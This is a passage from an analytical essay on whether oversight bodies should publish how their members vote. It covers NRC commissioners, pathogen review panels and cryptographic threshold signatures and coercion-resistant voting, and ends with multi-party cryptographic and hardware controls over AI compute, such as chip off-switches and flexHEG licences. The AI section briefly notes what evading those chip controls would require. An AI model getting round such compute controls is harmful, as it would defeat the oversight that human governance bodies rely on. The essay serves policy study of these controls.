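Much of this evidence comes from officials, who may dislike being watched and have reason to blame the law. Researchers also lacked a secret archive of earlier discussions like the one that made the Federal Reserve studies possible. Still, the two inquiries reached the same conclusion, and the law gives members an obvious reason to behave this way. Moving the discussion to staff also means more people know what a commissioner thinks before she votes.

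A rule the NRC adopted in 1985 allows three or more commissioners to talk without holding a public meeting if they stay well short of making a decision. The commission's procedures still include a form for recording such talks, with a caution to the participants (NRC, 2026).

### Votes cast weeks apart, and votes cast together

When a commissioner registers a vote, the NRC's system e-mails it to the other commissioners' offices. In the vote on reactor inspections, the first sheet was dated 24 September 2025 and the last 30 December, so the last voter could have read all the others. Commissioners can therefore answer one another's arguments, which is valuable because they seldom debate aloud, but they can also easily follow the majority.

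The advisory committees of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which advise the agency on matters such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, use a different method. Members once voted in turn, so the later ones heard what the earlier ones thought. In 2008 guidance, the FDA recommended that members discuss the question in public and then vote simultaneously. Each member's vote is then recorded by name, and members explain their reasons.

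Suppose five experts judge independently and each has a 70% chance of being right. If they vote at the same moment, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If the first votes aloud and the other four copy her, the committee will be right only 70% of the time, although its vote will be unanimous.

Simultaneous voting prevents members from copying each other's votes, but they can still copy opinions they heard in the discussion. It also doesn't protect them from coercion, because the names are released minutes later. The NRC could adopt the method and keep written reasons if its secretary held all five sheets until the last one arrived. Commissioners would then need another chance to respond to their colleagues' proposed changes.

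### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

On 13 June 2025 Hanson, who was no longer the chair, received an e-mail signed by a White House personnel official that dismissed him from the Commission with immediate effect and thanked him for his service, according to E&E News' *White House fires NRC commissioner*. Trump had first appointed him in 2020, and his latest term was due to run until 2029. The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reported that he was the first commissioner a president had fired since the NRC began work in 1975.

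Hanson said that Trump had removed him "without cause, contrary to existing law", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025). He told The Washington Times (2025) that the e-mail gave no reason. The law that created the NRC lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removing a commissioner. A White House spokeswoman said organizations are more effective when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", according to Siegel and Tamborrino (2025), in *President Trump Fires Democrat Nuclear Safety Commissioner*.

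There is no evidence that Trump was punishing a particular vote. The NRC's list of *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2025 Commission Papers* dates Hanson's vote on how long inspectors should stay at one plant to 12 June, the day before his dismissal, but commissioners vote so often that almost any dismissal would come soon after a vote. A better-documented source of friction is Trump's order of 23 May to reform the agency, in which he criticized its record on approving reactors. Hanson was also a Democrat, and Trump was removing Democrats from other independent agencies.

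A year later the Supreme Court removed much of the legal basis for Hanson's complaint. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, it ruled 6 to 3 that Congress could not limit the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a precedent from 1935. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that courts had at first applied that precedent broadly to such boards. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices carry no executive power, but his examples were federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The case did not concern the NRC directly, but a body that licenses reactors and enforces safety rules would struggle to qualify for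 the same exception.

### Voting without job security

When a president needed a valid reason to dismiss a commissioner, she could cite her published votes in court, using a careful written refusal as evidence that he was punishing her judgement rather than neglect of duty. If he needs no reason, that evidence has no legal use. It still has some political value, because senators and reporters can see that he dismissed someone who had just refused a licence.

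The president can use the same record to decide whom to dismiss. Suppose the NRC refuses a reactor licence by 3 to 2, and he wants it to vote again. Dismissing one of the three who refused would only produce a tie, so the request would still fail. He would have to dismiss two of them, leaving a 2 to 1 majority in favour and just enough members for a quorum. If he knew the count but not the names, and chose two of the five at random, he would have a 30% chance of picking two who had refused, whereas published names would let him identify them with certainty.

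Secrecy would protect the officials less than this suggests, because the president would know their parties and what they had said in speeches, and their colleagues and staff see each vote before it is published. The president could also wait for the Senate to confirm a replacement for one opponent.

Two commissioners have said publicly that they might be fired. At a Senate hearing in September 2025, Marzano said the NRC would not license a reactor that failed its safety standards, but called it a "possibility" that he could then be fired. Bradley Crowell said he could be fired any day "for reasons unknown". *Takeaways from the big Senate NRC hearing* (Camacho, Portuondo and Behr, 2025) also reports pressure unrelated to voting records. David Wright, then the chair, confirmed that a Department of Energy lawyer had told the NRC to expect to "rubber-stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense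 Department had approved. Wright said the NRC had pushed back.

Marzano objected to the Orano order less than six weeks after the Slaughter ruling, so the threat of dismissal had not silenced him. But he was objecting to a hearing procedure, which probably matters less to a president than a reactor does. Nobody yet knows how a commissioner would vote if a refusal stopped a project the White House badly wanted.

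The White House may also learn how commissioners voted before some decisions are final. In August 2026 the Commission adopted *Alternate Rulemaking Procedures for Finalizing Executive Order 14300 Rulemakings* (NRC, 2026) for the rules that Trump's reform order requires. After the commissioners vote on a significant rule, a draft note of their decision goes to the White House office that reviews regulations before the formal affirmation. If the draft notes follow the NRC's usual template for announcing votes, which names dissenters, White House staff will see those names while they can still press for a different vote.

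The new procedures also give commissioners 10 or 15 business days to vote on these rules, while the 2016 procedures generally allowed 60 for a final rule. The NRC says commissioners have already been closely involved in preparing the rules. Still, a shorter deadline limits how much a commissioner can prepare, even if the public will examine her vote closely.

### The bird flu vote of March 2012

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity falls between the NRC and an unnamed panel in openness. It advises the US government on research that could be misused, and its outside members are publicly known. In 2011 it considered two papers about H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each produced a form of the virus that spread through the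 air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

The board first advised unanimously that the journals leave out details that might help someone repeat the work. The government asked it to review revised versions, and it met in private on 29 and 30 March 2012. This time it voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing the main parts of Fouchier's. It announced the counts but not how each member voted. The government accepted the advice, and both papers appeared within three months.

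The count therefore left individual votes secret only on Fouchier's paper, and it soon became known that the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm was one of the six opponents. For an outsider with no other information, the chance that each of the other 17 voters had opposed publication fell only from 33% to 29%.

Osterholm had written to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to complain that the organizers had designed the meeting to favour publication. His letter leaked in April. The public already knew from the count that a third of the voters were unconvinced, but not whether the others had heard a fair presentation of the risks. Osterholm's signed criticism allowed outsiders to raise that question, although it was one dissenter's account and the NIH denied that the meeting was biased.

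### The panel without names

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It ended the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a four-step framework called P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight".

1. Scientists judged the proposal's scientific merit in the funding agency's normal grant review, usually at the NIH.
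2. The agency's staff decided whether the work was reasonably likely to create, transfer or use an "enhanced" pathogen, meaning one that could spread widely and cause serious disease in people and that someone had made more transmissible or more harmful. If so, they referred it to the department.
3. A panel with expertise in subjects such as biosafety, security, law and ethics assessed the proposal against eight criteria. Among other things, the benefits had to justify the risks, and there had to be no safer way to answer the same question.
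4. The panel made a recommendation, and the funding agency decided whether to pay for the work and on what conditions.

The panel's members only advised, as the hydrogen bomb advisers had in 1949, and the agency that wanted to fund an experiment made the final decision.

By early 2023 only three projects had reached the panel. The first two came from Kawaoka and Fouchier, whose work the department cleared in 2018. The public found out in February 2019, when Jocelyn Kaiser reported the approvals in *Science*.

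The small number could mean that few scientists proposed such work, or that agency staff referred too little of it. One disputed case involved EcoHealth Alliance, an American group that passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. The NIH decided that the project did not need the panel's review because those viruses had not been shown to infect people. Critics thought the NIH had read the definition too narrowly. Publishing the panel's votes would not have helped these critics, because the NIH made its decision without a panel vote.

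### Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Tom Inglesby, who directs a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, criticised the secrecy in February 2019 in a *Washington Post* article called "The U.S. is funding dangerous experiments it doesn't want you to know about". They doubted that anyone should do the flu experiments at all, and argued that people far from the laboratory had a stake in the decision because an accident could start a pandemic. But without the panel's reasoning, outsiders could not judge whether it had weighed the risks properly.

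The health department replied that it could not publish the reviews because they contained proprietary information and details that could affect competition for grants. Scientists need some protection for unpublished ideas, and a full review of a virus experiment might also include dangerous information. But the department could have removed those passages and still published its assessment of the benefits, the risks and the safer alternatives.

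The case for hiding the reviewers' names is stronger. Reviewers may criticize a famous virologist more freely if he can't identify them. Anonymity could also shield them from threats like those scientists and health officials received during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a criminal group can't approach panel members if it doesn't know who they are. But the reviewers' superiors in government do know, so anonymity doesn't protect them from their own employer.

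Anonymity is also hard to maintain. If a panel has 12 members, and each has a 2% chance of being exposed in any year, there is about a 70% chance that at least one name will come out within five years. While the names remain secret, the public can't check whether a reviewer has worked with the applicant or depends on the agency that wants to fund the project, or track which reviewers judged risks well.

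In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the department publish non-sensitive information about its reviews, including the expertise of the people involved and how they applied the criteria. This compromise would show whether the panel had, for example, enough specialists in laboratory accidents, without naming members and exposing them to threats. It would not reveal conflicts of interest, but an inspector with access to the names could check for them.

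### The rules after May 2025

In May 2024, the government published a broader policy to replace the P3CO framework a year later. It made research institutions responsible for identifying risky work and kept a federal review for the most dangerous category. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy took effect, Trump signed an executive order requiring the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days.

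Until then, agencies were to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", a term the order defines by the harm an experiment could cause. The order also ended funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. An institution that breaks the new rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The 120 days ended in early September 2025 without a replacement policy.

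The order requires institutions that receive federal money to report dangerous experiments, and it calls for a public source of information about those experiments, including any that agencies have stopped. Under such a system, the public could have learned about the flu experiments approved in 2018 without waiting for a journalist to report them. But the order does not require agencies to name the reviewers or publish how they voted.

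## Cryptography that shows approval without showing who approved

The members of the health department's panel stayed anonymous only as long as everyone who knew their names kept quiet. Cryptography depends less on people keeping secrets, because it can prove to the public, or to a machine that requires authorization, that enough keyholders approved an action without revealing which ones. Some schemes also hide how many approved. But someone can usually learn more than the public can, and most schemes do little to protect a keyholder who is threatened in person.

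### Splitting a secret

Secret sharing splits a number among several people so that only a large enough group can recover it. Suppose the number is 7, and any two of three keyholders should be able to recover it. A dealer hides it in the formula *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*, choosing the 3 at random, and does all the arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The first keyholder gets *f*(1) = 10. The second gets *f*(2), where 13 becomes 2, and the third gets *f*(3), where 16 becomes 5.

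The formula describes a straight line, and any two points on a line determine it. The first two shares are 10 and 2, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so going back one step from 10 gives 7. The second and third shares are 2 and 5, also a change of 3, and going back two steps from 2 gives −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. The first and third shares give 7 too, so someone who sees only the 7 can't tell which pair of keyholders recovered it.

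A keyholder can't learn anything about the secret from her share alone. If the first keyholder, whose share is 10, guesses that the secret is 4, a slope of 6 would fit, but every other guess also has a slope that fits. For a six-of-nine threshold, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that has terms up to *x*⁵, because it takes six points to determine such a curve. The dealer knows the secret, but keyholders can instead generate their shares jointly so that nobody ever knows it.

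### Signing without assembling the key

If the 7 were the key to a dangerous machine, secret sharing would protect it only until its first use, because whoever combined the shares would then know the key and could start the machine again without the others.

Threshold signatures can show that officials approved a decision without showing which ones did. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. In a threshold scheme, the secret key is split into shares. Each keyholder uses her share to compute a piece of the signature, and the pieces combine into a valid signature without anyone assembling the key.

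A common type, the Schnorr signature, uses the formula *z* = *r* + *c* × key, where *c* is a number that depends on the message and *r* is a fresh random number that keeps *z* from revealing the key. In the small example, the key is twice the first share minus the second (20 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11), so the first two keyholders can each compute part of the formula. Suppose *c* is 4.

- The first keyholder picks the random number 5 and sends 5 + 4 × 2 × 10 = 85, which becomes 8.
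- The second picks 9 and sends 9 − 4 × 2 = 1.
- The two pieces add up to 9.

Someone who knew the key and used 5 + 9 as the random number would have got 14 + 4 × 7 = 42, which also becomes 9. Neither keyholder has revealed her share. The 9 doesn't identify them, since another pair whose random numbers had the same total would also have produced it. Real schemes work the same way with numbers about 77 digits long.

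A signature of this kind proves only that enough keyholders approved. It looks the same whether the other three refused, were unavailable or would also have signed.

### Who still sees the signers

A person or computer has to collect the pieces. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (Boneh and Komlo, 2022) calls this collector the combiner. The combiner necessarily learns who contributed. Fellow signers often find out too, because in many schemes they exchange messages before computing their pieces, and some schemes give every signer the full list of contributors.

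Anyone watching the network may also learn who approved. If six of the nine keyholders send the combiner a message just before an approval appears, an observer can infer that those six approved without reading the messages. To prevent this, all nine could send messages of the same length at the same time, with those who refuse sending a useless piece. This would hide the votes from the observer, but the combiner could still reveal them.

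Schemes also differ in what they are designed to reveal. The signature in the example is a private threshold signature, which hides the signers from anyone who sees only the finished signature, whereas an accountable threshold signature identifies them. Boneh and Komlo give the example of a bank transfer that three of five executives must approve, where the bank wants to know whom to blame for a fraud. In the simplest accountable scheme, each approver signs with her own key and the signatures are listed together. Bitcoin users do this widely and call it "multisig".

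An accountable signature identifies who approved, as an attributed vote does. It reveals much less about the others, because a missing signature doesn't prove a refusal.

### Names under encryption

Boneh and Komlo's own scheme, TAPS, is a compromise between privacy and accountability. The public sees only that enough keyholders approved, but someone holding a secret tracing key can identify them if needed. Their general method turns any accountable signature scheme into a private, traceable one.

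1. The keyholders who approve make an ordinary accountable signature, which identifies them.
2. The combiner encrypts it so that only the tracing key can open it.
3. The combiner adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement here is that the encrypted package contains a valid accountable signature from enough members of this body.
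4. The combiner signs the whole package.

Anyone can check the proof and the combiner's signature. The body's public key contains only a commitment that hides the keyholders' individual keys, so outsiders don't even learn the threshold. If a decision later looks corrupt, the tracer can decrypt the package to identify the signers.

The combiner's signature stops an attacker from sending doctored packages to the tracer and learning from the answers. It also means a combiner who disappears can block an action that all nine keyholders want. The body can reduce that risk by storing a copy of the combiner's key elsewhere. Someone who stole the copy could not use it to forge an approval but might be able to weaken the signers' privacy.

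In TAPS, every valid signature carries an encrypted record of who signed, and the signers can't leave it out. A list kept by the combiner would be simpler, but Boneh and Komlo explain that corrupt signers could persuade the combiner not to record them, or delete the entry afterwards.

The scheme also protects people from false accusations. Under Boneh and Komlo's definition of security, an attacker who holds the tracing key, the combiner's key and the keys of any number of corrupt keyholders must still be unable to produce a valid approval that traces to someone who didn't sign it, or one that can't be traced at all. But tracing identifies only the key used, so if someone signed with a stolen key, the approval would trace to the keyholder it was stolen from.

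The general recipe is slow because the proof in step 3 is complicated, so Boneh and Komlo also designed two faster versions based on Schnorr signatures. For nine keyholders, the simpler of these produces a signature of 36 large numbers plus the combiner's own signature, or a little over a kilobyte at the usual sizes. The tracer can find the signers by trying every possible group, and there are only 84 groups when six of the nine keyholders must sign.

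### Who guards the tracing key

Boneh and Komlo point out that the signatures become fully private if the body destroys the tracing key and fully accountable if it publishes the key. The body could therefore delay disclosure by publishing the key after ten years. Since each key reveals who signed every approval made under it, the body would need a new key each year to release its records year by year.

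A government that gets the key can open the whole archive early and in private, as officials could with the hydrogen bomb advisers' opinions, and the keyholders may never know.

One remedy, which Boneh and Komlo mention, is to split the tracing key as well, so that, for example, three of five tracers must cooperate. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) goes further and assumes that combiners and tracers may be malicious. Its design spreads both jobs over many computers and does the sensitive work inside secure hardware, which is supposed to hide data even from the computer's owner. A tracer can identify the signers only if a set number of notaries help with the decryption.

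In that design, the signers choose the notaries, whose identities stay secret. This may reassure an honest keyholder who fears a hostile government, but it would also let six bribed keyholders choose notaries unlikely to help an investigator. An oversight body would probably want to choose the notaries itself.

*Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses*, by Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), likewise requires a group of hidden witnesses to endorse each tracing. Their prototype took 217 milliseconds to combine a signature from five signers and 370 milliseconds to trace it with five witnesses, which is fast enough for a small body. Hiding the witnesses makes them harder to threaten, but if they all live under one government, that government may be able to find and coerce enough of them.

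Tracers cannot recover information that the scheme never collected, however they are arranged. If a rival pays four of nine keyholders to refuse, the other five cannot meet the six-of-nine threshold, so there is no signature for an investigator to open with the tracing key.

### Adding up votes that stay encrypted

Ballot-style schemes also collect refusals. Every keyholder submits an encrypted yes or no, and the system checks whether there are enough yeses without decrypting any single vote. The Ordinos voting system (Küsters, Liedtke and colleagues, 2020) can do this and also keep the count secret.

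It relies on Paillier encryption, which allows encrypted numbers to be added without decrypting them. With very small numbers, the rule for encrypting a vote *m* might be to calculate 16^*m* × *r*¹⁵ and keep the remainder after dividing by 225. A yes is 1, a no is 0, and *r* is a random number that makes each ballot look different. A yes with *r* = 2 becomes 38, a yes with *r* = 4 becomes 34, and a no with *r* = 7 becomes 118. Multiplying the three results and taking the remainder again gives 131. Anyone can do that multiplication, but only someone with the decryption key can tell that 131 stands for 2 yeses.

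In Ordinos, several trustees each hold a share of the decryption key. Together they run a protocol that compares the encrypted total with an encrypted 6. They decrypt only the encrypted result, which is 1 if the total is at least 6 and 0 otherwise. They also publish proofs that they followed the procedure, so outsiders can check the result without seeing the count.

Each ballot also needs a proof that it contains a permitted vote. Otherwise a keyholder could encrypt a 6 instead of a 1 and approve the action alone.

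Keyholders who want to refuse must also submit a ballot. Ordinos hides how people voted, but its published list of ballots shows who voted. If refusers stayed away, everyone on the list would be identifiable as an approver. When all nine keyholders submit a ballot, the list doesn't reveal how any of them voted.

The trustees are a weak point, much like the tracer in TAPS. If enough of them collude, they can decrypt every ballot. The keyholders could act as trustees themselves, but then a large enough group of them could read the others' votes.

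A voting device could also change a vote before encrypting it. Ordinos lets voters test their devices by making them reveal how they encrypted a ballot, which the voter then discards. Voters can also check later that their real ballot appears on the list. If each keyholder has an 80% chance of doing each check, an attacker who switches one vote escapes notice up to 20% of the time, and one who switches three escapes at most 0.8% of the time. That is good protection in a national election, where changing the result may require thousands of switches. But one switch is enough to turn a 6 to 3 approval into a refusal, so everyone on a small body has to check every time.

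A simpler design lets a few officials learn the count and publish only the result, as many organizations already do. *Kryvos* (2022) presents a version in which outsiders can verify that the announced result is correct. This design adds a few more people who could leak the count.

### What a refusal still gives away

Even a perfect system must announce whether the action can go ahead, and that announcement alone changes what outsiders should believe about each keyholder's vote. Suppose each of nine keyholders independently has a 70% chance of approving. Before the announcement, an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that any particular keyholder refused.

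The body falls short of six approvals 27.0% of the time. If a given member refuses, at least six of the other eight must approve, and the body falls short 44.8% of the time. The chance that both she and the body refuse is therefore 0.3 × 0.448, or 13.4%. Dividing this by 27.0% gives 49.7%, so learning that the body refused raises the probability that any given member refused from 30% to about 50%. Learning that the body approved lowers it to 23%.

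Küsters and colleagues measure privacy by how much a person's vote changes what outsiders are likely to see. If she approves instead of refusing, the chance that the body refuses falls from 45% to 19%, a gap of about 25 percentage points, which is also the chance that her vote decides the outcome. If the body published the count as well, the same measure would be about 30 points. Hiding the count therefore adds only a little privacy on a small body that often comes close to its threshold. It helps most after a lopsided vote, because outsiders can't tell a unanimous approval from a narrow one.

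An outsider who controls some of the votes can learn much more. Küsters and colleagues describe a "balancing attack", in which dishonest voters make the result so close that it depends heavily on one honest vote. If an outsider controls five keyholders on the six-of-nine body and has them all approve, but the body still refuses, he knows that the other four all refused. If he instead controls three and has them refuse, but the body still approves, he knows that the other six all approved.

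Hiding the vote count defeats the cheap bribery contract in Dal Bó's model, but only while the keyholders can't show the briber how they voted.

### Receipts and surrendered keys

A keyholder who knows the random number in her encrypted ballot can use it as a receipt to prove how she voted. In the small example, she tells the outsider that she encrypted a 1 with *r* = 2. He divides 16 × 2¹⁵ by 225, gets a remainder of 38, and finds 38 beside her name on the public list. Ordinary software would not show her the random number for a ballot she has cast, but she could probably extract it if she controls her own device.

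Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, point out that in an ordinary encrypted election the outsider can also encrypt a ballot himself, give it to the voter and check that she posts it. Or he can demand her secret key, check that it matches her public key and vote in her place.

Threshold signatures have a similar problem with surrendered keys, since an outsider with six of them can approve anything. Signers may also be able to recognize their signature later by the random numbers they used to make it. Boneh and Komlo suggest a way for the combiner to prevent this in TAPS but leave the details to future work.

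Cryptographers call a voting scheme receipt-free if voters can't prove how they voted even when they want to. Juels and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because an outsider can still give orders he can check, such as an order not to vote. If approval requires six of nine keyholders, an outsider who keeps four from voting blocks the action. If the scheme publishes who voted, he can see that they obeyed.

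The outsider can also order a keyholder to vote at random, using material she can't read. He never learns how she voted, but her vote no longer reflects her judgement. If approval takes six of nine keyholders, and each would otherwise approve with a probability of 70%, the body approves about 73% of the time. Forcing all nine to vote as if by coin toss reduces this to 25%.

### Fake credentials

Juels and colleagues proposed a stronger standard, coercion resistance, under which someone who threatens a voter can't tell whether she obeyed. She can therefore pretend to comply and vote as she likes.

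In one scheme, each voter receives a secret number, called a credential, when she registers. The registrar publishes an encrypted copy of it beside her name. To vote, she encrypts her choice and her credential and posts both through an anonymous channel, so nobody can see who sent the ballot. After voting ends, the officials counting the votes shuffle the ballots and compare the encrypted credentials with the published list. They discard any ballot whose credential isn't on the list, without learning who cast the rest.

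If someone demands a voter's credential, she invents a number and hands it over, and he can't tell it from a real one. The officials who count the votes throw out any ballot he casts with it, and she votes later with her real credential. An order not to vote also fails, because nobody can see whether she voted.

This requires her to receive the credential safely, find a moment alone to use it, keep it hidden, and lie convincingly to someone who may be threatening her family. The anonymous channel also means the body can no longer tell which keyholders are neglecting their duty to vote.

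The main technical drawback that Juels and colleagues acknowledged is that the work of counting grows with the square of the number of voters. This is a serious obstacle for a country but hardly matters for a committee of nine.

A small body has a different problem, because the count shows how many ballots had bad credentials. If the outsider casts one ballot and sees exactly one rejected, he knows that the keyholder cheated him. Juels and colleagues suggest that honest voters, officials or even other outsiders add fake ballots of their own. A body of nine would have to do this at every vote, even routine ones, so that a rejected ballot never looks unusual. It would also need a hidden count like the one in Ordinos, because Juels and colleagues' scheme publishes the totals.

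Some newer schemes avoid fake credentials by letting people vote again. A keyholder under threat can vote as ordered and replace her vote later, unless the person threatening her stays until voting closes. A 2024 system called Loki tried to solve this by having each ballot include a hidden list of the earlier ballots the voter had cast freely. The server ignores any ballot with a wrong list, so a voter under threat can give a false list.

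Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026), in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion*, found that an attacker can sometimes guess the true list, especially early in an election, before the voter has had much time to build up a complicated history. They supported this with data from Estonian elections. They also found a way to detect whether a voter had obeyed an order not to vote.

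More generally, Qiao and colleagues proved that a large class of schemes, including all the well-known designs, can't stop last-minute coercion unless voters and officials have agreed on a secret in advance. Distributing secrets safely to millions of people in a national election is hard, but nine keyholders could collect theirs in person on the day they take office.

Coercion resistance also can't hide the result itself, so an outsider can still threaten to punish everyone if the body refuses.

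### The cryptologists who could not open their own election

Spreading a key among several people protects it from misuse but creates more chances to lose it. In autumn 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an election to fill seven posts, including president. The IACR (2025) announced that it would use Helios, the open-source voting system that Ordinos extends.

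Three trustees each held part of the decryption key. The association required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to read the votes. One trustee then lost his part. In an announcement that Gutmann (2025) reproduced in *When your security is too secure*, the association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that it was technically impossible to obtain the result.

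The trustee was Moti Yung, as Schneier (2025) reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association cancelled the election and decided to rerun it with a two-of-three threshold. heise online's *WTF* noted that the election page publicly showed which trustee's key was missing.

Suppose each of three trustees has a 2% chance of losing their key. If all three keys are needed, the election fails about 5.9% of the time. If any two are enough, it fails about 0.12% of the time, but two dishonest trustees can then read every vote.

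A six-of-nine body can lose three keys and still approve an action, but each remaining keyholder then has a veto. With threshold signatures, outsiders can't distinguish a lost key from a refusal, so a nervous keyholder might lose hers on purpose before a difficult decision. If the tracer in TAPS loses the tracing key and has no copy, earlier approvals remain valid but nobody can trace them.

### What people use today

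Widely used schemes hide less than those in research papers. Bitcoin multisig shows which keys approved a payment, although an outsider may not know who owns them. According to 2025 lecture slides from the National Technical University of Athens, the voting system Helios has handled about two million votes, including those in elections at universities and the Association for Computing Machinery, and is suitable for settings with little coercion. Helios always publishes the full count.

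Governments have also used cryptography in political elections. Baloglu, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) rank Swiss Post's system among the most advanced deployed for this purpose. It protects the privacy of votes and lets people verify the result, but they argue that it needs more work to address the case where the component that sets up the election is corrupt.

In a test with three trustees and five candidates, a proof-of-concept version of Ordinos completed the main part of the count in less than two minutes, though a trusted party had prepared the keys and some other material beforehand. *Post-Quantum Secure Instantiation of the Ordinos E-Voting System* (Wabartha, 2025) presents work on a version meant to withstand quantum computers. The two later schemes for supervised tracing are also prototypes. A body that wanted traceable approvals, a hidden count and protection from coercion would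 have to combine several of these designs, and its nine officials would have to keep their keys safe.

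## The cases compared, and a keyholder body for AI compute

Governments have put pressure on members of both open and secretive bodies. The table starts with the bodies that told outsiders least.

| Body | What outsiders see, and when | Who sees the rest | Who chooses the members | Known or alleged pressure | What the rule failed to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pathogen panel | Almost nothing | Health officials | Health department | None known | Doubts about its judgement |
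| Hydrogen bomb advisers, 1949 | Extracts in 1954, most of the report in 1974 | Officials, including later ones | US president | Oppenheimer lost his clearance | Hostile use of the advice |
| FIFA committee, 2010 | The result, without names | Nobody officially | Football's regional bodies | Alleged bribes | Bribery, if prosecutors are right |
| EU Court of Justice | A joint judgment | The judges | Governments, for renewable terms | None known | Nobody can check |
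| ECB Governing Council | An account without names, after some weeks | Members, staff and guests | National governments, for most members | None proven | Leaks and public quarrels |
| WTO Appellate Body | Reasons and unsigned dissents | Colleagues and staff | All member states, each with a veto | The US blocked Chang's second term | Blame for the whole panel |
| Reserve Bank of Australia | The count, the same day | Members, including the head of the Treasury | Australian government | None known | Guesses about who dissented |
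| Reserve Bank of New Zealand, since April 2026 | Names, the same day | Members and a Treasury observer | New Zealand government | None known | Too early to tell |
| Federal Reserve | Names the same day, transcripts after five years | Members and staff | US president for governors, regional boards for bank heads | Trump tried to dismiss Cook | More deference from newcomers |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Names and comments, usually with the decision | Staff, and the White House for some draft rules | US president | Trump dismissed Hanson | A retreat from public debate |
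| International Criminal Court | Names and reasons, with the judgment | The judges | Member states, for a single term | US sanctions on nine judges | Punishment by a non-member |

All five known acts of government pressure came from the US, and the dismissals of Cook and Hanson may have had nothing to do with their votes. Other governments may behave no better. American presidents announce dismissals and sanctions, and reporters and courts then examine them, but a finance minister who telephones a central bank governor leaves little record. "None known" is therefore weak evidence that a secretive body is safe from pressure.

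### Who can punish a keyholder

Secrecy did not protect the 1949 advisers from their own government, which held the records. It works better against an outsider who cannot see the records, such as a criminal group. The ICC also faced an outsider, but one powerful enough to punish judges for taking part in a case, regardless of how they voted.

The number of governments that control a member's job also matters. Each national governor at the ECB depends on one government for a second term, so secrecy has a clear purpose there. The WTO shared the decision among all its members but let any one of them block it. The Federal Reserve divides the power more usefully, because the president doesn't choose the regional bank heads.

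A single term makes it safer to publish votes, though it doesn't protect a member's bank account or her next job.

The pathogen panel published neither reasons nor votes. A body that approves AI training runs could easily repeat that mistake, since a cryptographic approval contains no explanation.

### Proposals for shared control of AI chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggested dividing the "start switch" for large AI jobs among several parties, who would hold digital votes and vetoes. Chips would begin a job only after every party had signed it cryptographically. The parties could include regulators, independent auditors or an international body, and they could control the running of finished models as well as the training of new ones. The precedent is a nuclear weapons lock that takes more than one authorized person to open.

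The paper's main objection to shared control is that it gives great power to anyone with a veto, who could block useful research. The benefit is that it stops one reckless actor from imposing a risk on everybody. Keyholders must also know enough about a training run to judge it, although some details may be trade secrets. The paper suggests that developers might use zero-knowledge proofs to show certain facts about a run without revealing the rest. That would help the keyholders but leave them less to say in a public explanation.

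A later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), describes how chips could enforce the keyholders' decisions. Thousands of small circuits spread across each chip would control parts it needs to work.

1. Each circuit starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on.
2. The authorizer signs a licence that is valid only for one particular random number.
3. The circuit checks the licence and increases its allowance.
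4. When the allowance runs out, the circuit stops the part it controls, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

Someone who wanted to escape control would have to disable most of these circuits without damaging the rest of the chip.

A related design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), puts a security processor beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that such chips could require a licence signed by all or a majority of a group of governments, or a separate signature for a particular training run.

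In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask who should sign changes to the rules built into these chips. They focus on a small group of major states that must all agree. They warn that under a k-of-n threshold, other states could combine against one that lacked the votes to block them, for example by slowing down a type of chip it mainly uses. In a six-of-nine body, a state would need four votes to be sure of blocking a proposal. Aarne and Petrie expect powerful states to demand a veto, though states that can't predict who will be outvoted might accept a threshold.

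### Who would see the approvals

These proposals mostly don't examine whether votes should be secret. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes the votes and vetoes without saying who could see them. Aarne and Petrie discuss who must sign, but not who may read the signatures. Ansari's list of open questions about shared control includes how to choose signatories and what to do when one doesn't respond, but not secrecy.

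The chip's design might determine whether approvals are secret or recorded. Aarne and Petrie expect manufacturers to store each approving state's public key in the chip. If the chip then checks a separate signature from each state, anyone who obtains the signed file can see which states approved, so the body would have an attributed record of approvals even if nobody had decided it should.

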